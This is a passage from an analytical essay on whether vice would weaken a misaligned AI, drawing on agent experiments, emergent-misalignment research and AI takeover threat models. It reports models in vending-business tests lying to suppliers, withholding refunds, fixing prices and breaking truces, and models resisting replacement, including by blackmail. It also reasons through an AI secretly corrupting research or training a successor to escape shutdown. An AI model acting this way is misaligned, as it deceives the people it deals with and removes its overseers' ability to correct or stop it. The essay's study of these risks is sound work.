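where *r* is the proportion of cooperators. They come out ahead if they make up just over 1% of the population. Agents that could reliably recognise their own copies might therefore work together safely in a world full of cheats. The agents in July couldn't be sure of this, since anyone on the board could post under any name, which is why some of them started to sign their messages.

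The agents could also correct one another's mistakes, which counts against the idea that wrongdoers can't stand criticism. When one agent confidently forecast when their machines would restart and was wrong, others soon said so. But the whole group made a more important mistake by spending days trying to get around a check on their methods that OpenAI wasn't using.

### Dishonest shopkeepers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had little reason to cheat one another, but agents in a test called Vending-Bench often have reason to. Andon Labs, a company in San Francisco, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business. According to TechFeed, the model has to negotiate with suppliers, set prices and deal with customers, and only its final bank balance counts. In a version called the Arena, several models compete in the same place and can email, trade with and pay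 one another.

In the first version of the test, agents failed mostly through incompetence. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't get its machine stocked, a failure that ruthlessness would not have prevented. The model wrote to a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed, and then complained about being charged fees.

A year later, ruthlessness seemed to help an agent make money. In a test reported in TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with $3,591. Claude promised a refund to a customer who had bought an out-of-date Snickers bar, then decided not to pay it because every dollar mattered. In the Arena, it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water.

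Later results were mixed. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics against a rival that lied to suppliers and refused refunds. The report relies on a post by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and so isn't a neutral source, though he was citing Andon Labs' results. A month later, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 made less money than earlier versions but behaved better. It still joined price cartels, though less often, and the company found no cases of it deceiving anyone or seeking power.

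This comparison is a limited test of whether honesty costs money, even though the models came from the same company only a few months apart. Opus 4.8 was also bad at dealing with hostile agents, so it may have lost money because others took advantage of it, and an honest agent can still check whether a supplier is overcharging it. The next model, Claude Fable 5, didn't settle the question either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it went back to lying to suppliers, planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

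The July 2026 Arena compared newer models. The balances in the table come from TechFeed. The numbers of broken truces come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and cover all the runs.

| Model | Final balance | Truces broken in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

The model that broke the most truces came second, and the one that broke the fewest came last. The winner, Sol, wasn't honest either. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account in which all three models were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. As soon as they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

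To see why this was tempting, suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day from the cheapest machine, and split evenly if prices are the same. At $2.15, each model sells 100 bottles and makes $65 a day. At $2.14, Sol sells all 300, if it has enough stock, and makes $192. If the others then start a price war that wipes out everyone's profit, Sol gives up the $65 a day it would have made. So breaking the agreement earns Sol more only if the agreement would otherwise have lasted less than three days. Sol had told the others that they would all sell out within a couple of days, so it may not have had much to lose.

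Opus 5 seems to have cheated nearly everyone it dealt with. TechRepublic reports that the model invented quotes from rival suppliers to get lower prices, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six rounds of the Arena. It recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law, but later proposed it anyway. When it ran a business without rival models, it finished with an average of $11,182 over five runs, the highest on the leaderboard.

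The dishonest models have often done well, but this may be because they were better at business. A fairer test would run the same model many times, instruct it to be honest in half of the runs, and compare the balances. The existing test also makes dishonesty look safer than it might be in real life, because it ends after a year and counts only money, so refusing a customer a refund lowers the score only if he stops buying.

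### Models trained to behave badly

Another way to separate vice from ability is to make a single model behave worse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In about a fifth of its answers, it gave dangerous advice or said things such as that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more generally.

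If vice damaged the ability to think, misaligned models should be less coherent. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports that an earlier model trained on insecure code gave coherent answers only 67% of the time. The paper's own models, trained on other kinds of bad material such as harmful medical advice, gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, but 99% of their answers were coherent. So the earlier model's incoherence seems to have come from the training on code rather than from its bad behaviour.

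Coherence is a low standard, though. Another AI model judged whether each answer made sense, and a person can give a clear answer and still be unable to run a business for a year. A more useful test would measure whether misalignment alone makes a model worse at long, difficult tasks.

### Agents far more capable than these

Some of the weaknesses that models showed in these tests have already started to disappear. In a February 2025 test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed its imaginary business. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was turning $500 into more than $10,000 while lying to its suppliers. Similarly, the GPT-5-mini town died because its agents didn't remember to recharge, so its death is little evidence about models that do.

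The effect of greater ability on trust between agents is harder to predict. More capable agents might be better at making false promises, but they might also be better at spotting them, and could use signed messages or automatic payments to make sure that others kept their word. Failed bribes like those in the Grok town and broken truces like those in the Arena could therefore become more or less common as models improve.

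The Hugging Face attack is better evidence on this point because it shows that some agents can already disregard outsiders and still work together. That refutes the claim that such agents never can, but one case doesn't show how often they would succeed, or whether more capable agents with different aims would stay united once they had something valuable to divide. The agents in July also ran on computers that other people controlled, and most of the coordinators were still giving orders when they all stopped at once.

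## Whether the claim protects people from a capable misaligned AI

People could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because people controlled the computers the agents ran on. Only the absolute reading of the claim that evil is impotent supports expecting a much more capable misaligned AI to fail even if nobody stopped it. On the comparative reading, a misaligned AI has less power than it would have had with virtue, but it may still have far more than people do. On the statistical reading, most misaligned AIs would fail, but one exception could still do the harm.

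Suppose that a virtuous AI would have *P* times the power of the whole human race, and that vice would cost an equally able AI a fraction *d* of that power. The vicious AI is still stronger than the human race if

$$(1-d)\,P > 1, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad P > \frac{1}{1-d}$$

If vice removes nine-tenths of the AI's power, the AI is still stronger than humanity as long as *P* is above 10. An AI that would have been 1,000 times as strong as humanity would still be 100 times as strong. These numbers are only an illustration, since no single scale of power can rank every pair of agents.

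The arguments for the claim describe real weaknesses, but each weakness depends on a condition that human wrongdoers usually meet and an AI might not.

### Doing without human helpers

La Boétie's tyrant needs other people to spy and fight for him, and they can refuse. In August 1991, when Communist hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. The coup collapsed in three days.

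Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They are mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize a country. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, and that loyalty would remain when an army or ministry adopted them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup and design weapons for it.

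A commenter on the paper points out that a plotter of this kind would still have to trust the AI to seize power for him, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. A misaligned AI could keep the power it seized. If the AI handed the power over as instructed, that would be some evidence that its makers had aligned it well, but the people he then ruled might still not be safe.

For now, an AI that wanted to take over a country would need many people's help. It could pay them, and they wouldn't have to share its aims or even know what it was. But some would find out and refuse, so the need for helpers protects people today. That protection weakens as machines replace soldiers and clerks.

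### When one side is much stronger

Hume thought that we would owe no justice to creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment, and people might one day be such creatures to an AI. Hobbes had pointed out that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others. One way is to wait until the stronger person is asleep, but an AI doesn't sleep, and while a person has only one body, an AI may have copies in many places. If people have a 99% chance of finding each hidden copy, and each search is independent, they have a 37% chance of finding all of 100 copies and a 0.004% chance of finding all of 1,000. These figures are too pessimistic, because in practice one copy might lead people to others.

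Writers on AI risk often compare an AI takeover to the conquest of one people by another. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in Peru, where the emperor had an army of tens of thousands. The Incas paid a roomful of gold as ransom, but Pizarro had Atahualpa killed anyway.

The conquerors then turned on each other, much as Plato would have predicted. Pizarro fell out with his partner, Diego de Almagro, and Pizarro's brother Hernando had Almagro executed in 1538. Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro three years later. The Incas still did not regain their country, and Spain ruled Peru for nearly three centuries.

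The comparison has limits. Pizarro had horses and steel, but he also had thousands of local allies, and he arrived just after an epidemic and a civil war. He came from a continent that the Incas couldn't reach, whereas today's AI systems run in buildings that their possible victims own. The conquest of Peru shows that a small force can take over a large society and that treachery among the victors doesn't necessarily save the losers. It doesn't show how likely an AI is to get into a position like Pizarro's.

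The East India Company is a better comparison for an indifferent AI. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants who wanted to trade in spices. Two centuries later it taxed Bengal and had an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian. Its directors wanted profits, and governing the country turned out to be a way of getting them, though they had no wish to harm Indians.

### Getting caught

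Repeated dealings keep a knave honest if other people can detect and punish his cheating. Here people have an advantage over an AI that they don't have over one another, because every copy of a model has much the same dispositions. We learn nothing about the shop next door when we catch a shopkeeper cheating, but if we catch one copy of a model cheating, we learn that the other copies are probably disposed to cheat too.

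Suppose that copies of a model cheat 10,000 times, with a 0.1% chance of discovery each time. The chance that somebody discovers at least one case is more than 99.99%. The company can then retrain or withdraw every copy at once, which nobody can do with dishonest shopkeepers.

A misaligned AI that cheats often will probably get caught. But one with the judgement of Hume's sensible knave would behave well in nearly all its dealings and wait to cheat until nobody could punish it afterwards. Resisting many small temptations would then be weak evidence that it would resist a large one.

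### Why copies might cooperate

A group of misaligned systems might also be able to cooperate without moral virtue. Suppose two copies of a machine both want there to be as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them. One has enough steel to make 10, but the other is more efficient and could make 15 from the same steel. The first hands over its steel because that produces more paperclips. It doesn't need a sense of fairness or a promise of repayment, and neither copy has a reason to cheat the other. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also copies of one model, though nobody knows how much of their cooperation this explains.

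The result depends on the machines' goals. If the first machine's goal is only to make clips *itself*, it loses 10 by handing over the steel and gains nothing, so the two copies have the same trouble cooperating as Plato's band of thieves. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks such self-referring goals are likely to be the default, because developers have to reward a system for what it does itself. It would learn very little from rewards for paperclips that other people made. Salib adds that large organisations often end up doing things that none of their members wanted.

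Copies of an AI may not cooperate with each other, but even rival AI systems might find cooperation easier than people do. Salib mentions two ways this could happen. AI systems could show each other the part of their code that determines what they will do, provided that the other side can understand it. An exact copy could also partly infer another copy's plans from its own.

### The passions that ruin tyrants

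Many tyrants fall because of their own feelings. The Khmer Rouge saw traitors everywhere and killed their own officials. Other rulers have punished advisers for bringing bad news, or gone on hurting people after it stopped being useful. An indifferent AI need not have any of these feelings. Bostrom's sand-counting machine wouldn't enjoy anybody's suffering or resent an insult, and pride wouldn't stop it from noticing that a plan was failing.

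It might have other irrational drives instead. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith describes the worry that current training methods will produce a tangle of strange, inhuman motives that happen to lead to good scores. Salib gives the example of a program that researchers trained to open chests, each of which used up one key, in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. This wasted time, but it still opened the chests.

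Drives like these could make an AI blunder in a situation unlike its training. It might overestimate its chances and try to take power while people could still stop it, which would be lucky for us and a useful warning. But Carlsmith worries that strange motives will lead a more powerful AI to behave catastrophically, so we can't count on its mistakes being harmless to us.

### A century to catch up

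Even a real weakness needs time to have an effect. Suppose that a vicious agent starts with 100 times the resources of its rivals. It grows at 10% a year while they grow at 15%, because it wastes effort and nobody trusts it. They catch up after *t* years, when

$$100 \times 1.10^t = 1.15^t, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln(1.15/1.10)} \approx 104$$

After ten years the vicious agent still has 64 times as much as they do. The next table keeps the same growth rates and changes the size of the lead.

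| Vicious agent's lead at the start | Years until its rivals catch up |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 16 |
| 10 times | 52 |
| 100 times | 104 |
| 1,000 times | 155 |

The growth rates also matter. If AI made everything grow much faster, say at 100% a year for the vicious agent and 150% for its rivals, the rivals would overcome a hundredfold lead in about 21 years.

In all these cases the vicious agent loses in the long run, as the defender of the claim says. But the calculation assumes that the vicious agent leaves its rivals alone while they catch up, and an agent with 64 times their resources could probably stop them from growing. The rivals might also be other AI systems, in which case people could lose whichever side won.

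### Tournaments in which hoarding failed

Defenders can reply that this assumes a head start the ruthless agent would never get, because grabbing resources is a bad strategy. Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals would nearly all want more resources, since resources help with almost anything. Chris Santos-Lang tested the strategy of grabbing resources in computer tournaments like Axelrod's, in which programs had to divide scarce resources. A program that took turns won, and programs that hoarded did badly against advanced turn-takers. *Why we might freely relinquish our autonomy to AI* describes the study, *The Prices of Autonomy in Resource Division*, as still under review.

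*MAD Chairs* (Santos-Lang, 2025) also offers a proof about a game with too few chairs for the players. Some players follow a caste strategy, which ranks them and keeps giving the best places to those at the top. The others take turns. The lowest-ranked caste player would do better in the long run if everyone took turns, so he changes strategy. The player above him is now the lowest and changes for the same reason. This continues until everybody takes turns.

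The proof in *MAD Chairs* assumes that these are the only two strategies and that the game goes on indefinitely. In the game, no player can lock the others out of the room or build more chairs and keep them. The strongest player gives up a good seat only because the others can make the old arrangement not worth keeping. The argument therefore holds only while the players are roughly equal, and it doesn't apply to an AI that is far stronger than everyone else. The tournaments also tested only the strategies that people had thought to enter.

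Santos-Lang also sees a drawback for people in the results. The winning strategy is too complicated to follow without a computer, so people who insist on deciding for themselves which lane to drive in or which job to apply for will tend to get less than a fair share. To get one, they may have to let a machine decide.

### Whether a single ruler would break apart

A different argument accepts that one AI might win and says that it couldn't stay in one piece. In Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, published in December 2023, Wolf Tivy attacks the idea of a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single agent that controls the world's future. His argument goes roughly like this:

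1. Any set of values is a simplified guess about the world, and an agent that changes the world enough will find that its values no longer fit.
2. A very large agent has to divide its work among parts, as a government does among armies, spies and ministries, and the parts acquire interests of their own.
3. Parts of an organisation cooperate mainly because they face an outside enemy, and an agent that rules the world has none.
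4. So the parts will compete and sometimes fight, and the agent will lose both its unity and its original values.

Tivy adds that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent about twenty years trying to design an agent that could provably keep its values, and failed. He suspects the obstacle is mathematical, because theorems by Gödel and others limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

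The second step seems right about human governments, but it is less clear for an AI made of copies with one shared goal. The mathematical point is weaker. An agent may keep its values for a long time even if nobody can prove that it will, just as a bridge can stand for centuries even if its builder never proved that it would.

Even if Tivy is right, the weakness would be lasting but would appear only after the AI has taken over the world, too late to help people. Similarly, after the Mongol empire broke up, its parts went on ruling other people. Tivy doesn't claim that the weakness would protect anyone. He rejects the orthogonality thesis because he thinks no intelligence could stably serve an arbitrary goal, but he still concludes, "If AGI works, it will cause human extinction." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) He expects the new systems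 to struggle with one another, as living things always have, in a world with no place for humans.

### Chips and power stations

The defenders' strongest point at present is that AI systems depend on human work, which is close to what Rand said about looters. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, use them. Other people mine the materials, run the power stations and replace the parts that wear out. If an AI killed all these people tomorrow, its hardware would fail within a few years.

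This gives a patient AI a strong reason not to kill everyone now. It gives people less protection against an AI that takes control and keeps them working. The workers also can't easily withdraw their support the way Galt and his friends did, because they may not know they are supporting the AI. An engineer at a power station would have to find out that a misaligned AI was running in an ordinary data centre before cutting it off.

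AI will stop depending on people for its hardware if machines learn to build and repair machines, which many companies are trying to achieve. This dependence also wouldn't restrain an AI with a short-term goal, which might not care if its hardware failed afterward. The need for chips therefore gives people more time, perhaps a lot more. But that need has nothing to do with vice, since a virtuous AI would need chips from the same factories.

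### Successors it could not trust

An AI could try to escape its weaknesses by building a more capable version of itself. Many writers assume that it would, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib argues that it would have good reason not to. The new version might have different goals, and could then take the old one's resources or destroy it, which is what people fear from AI. (He says that "fear" and similar words are metaphors when he applies them to machines.)

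Salib argues that the AI might not know how to solve this problem by giving its successor the same goal. Developers train a system by scoring its results with a formula, but the system may learn to pursue something that merely went along with high scores. Similarly, natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, but people ended up caring about food and sex for their own sake.

A machine whose developers rewarded it for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it used the same scoring formula to train a better machine, the new one might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster, and come to value casting. The new machine would make more paperclips, but by the first machine's standards it would be wasting good metal. The first machine couldn't just copy its goal of bending metal into the second, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers inside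 the first machine that nobody knows how to read.

Whether an AI holds back for this reason depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: understanding the danger, improving itself, and making sure a successor shares its goals. Salib thinks they will come in that order. Most people can understand the danger, only a few can build better AI, and nobody has solved the alignment problem, which the third ability requires. He therefore expects progress to level off when AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems have any influence over it.

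Current AI models may not have much say in whether superhuman systems are built. AI companies already use them to help build the next models, and they mostly follow instructions. Salib admits that people might push on to superhuman systems by themselves. He suggests that AI systems could prevent this by secretly corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. That would slow development, but people's safety would then depend on AI systems deceiving them.

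But the threat of replacement could also lead an AI to train a successor it can't trust. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being switched off within a year and replaced by a model with other goals. If it waits, its goals have a 10% chance of surviving. Secretly training a successor that has a 20% chance of sharing those goals would double that chance, so it may be the AI's best option.

Running the same system on faster hardware would be a safer kind of improvement. Salib notes that this might require building a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and that a mind running at very high speed could develop new priorities anyway.

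The difficulty of trusting successors is real, but it discourages an AI from improving itself only until an AI solves the alignment problem. If an AI solves it before people do, the AI can improve itself without risk to its goals. In the meantime, Salib expects plenty of danger from systems that haven't improved themselves, which could still hack, deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. A virtuous AI would have the same difficulty, since it couldn't be sure that its successor would be virtuous.

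### A virtuous AI could also take control

If vice won't reliably make an AI weak, developers could try to make it virtuous. *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) reports that this may solve one problem but worsen another.

Del Pinal and colleagues used constitutional AI. In this method, a model criticises and rewrites answers according to a written set of principles, the constitution, and developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. The researchers wrote three constitutions. A "virtuous" one, based on Aristotle's ethics, required the model to pursue excellence, to be honest and just, and to value its own autonomy and dignity. A "subordinate" one, based on his account of natural slaves, required it to accept the role and goals humans gave it. The third was a general set of rules about being helpful and harmless.

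The researchers tested whether people could get the models to help with crimes, weapons or misinformation. They also looked for attitudes and behaviour that would threaten human control if a very capable AI had them. For example, they asked models whether they would endorse any of 779 statements, such as that the best way to achieve their goals was to get as much power as possible. They also gave models jobs in imaginary organisations that planned to replace or restrict them, and let the models find out about the plans.

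The virtuous models were the most likely to endorse the worrying statements. In the imaginary organisations, they resisted the plans more than the subordinate models did. When the researchers gave more and more virtuous examples to a model that already had the general safety training, it endorsed more of the worrying statements, while subordinate examples had the opposite effect. In the tests of misuse, however, the virtuous models were among the safest, and the subordinate models were the most willing to help with harmful requests.

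Part of this result follows from how the researchers defined virtue and risk. They told the virtuous models to value autonomy and then found that the models valued it. Their measure of resistance counted both an AI that politely asked its employer to reconsider and one that used blackmail. Moral virtue, in the sense of caring about others and treating them rightly, needn't include a desire for independence. A kind and modest AI might accept correction because it knew it could be wrong. Del Pinal and colleagues say that other ideas of flourishing deserve study, though they doubt that a highly capable agent could flourish while remaining subordinate.

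They are also careful about what "existential risk" means in their title. They measured traits that would give a very capable AI more independence and more ability to control people, and did not find that virtuous models were inclined to hurt anyone. Such an AI might well let people flourish, but that would be at least partly its decision.

So even if the absolute reading were true, and every very powerful agent had to be virtuous, people might still lose control of their future. A virtuous AI might refuse to let its engineers switch it off. It might also refuse to help with the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe, whereas a subordinate AI would be more likely to help if the plotter was the person it had learned to obey.
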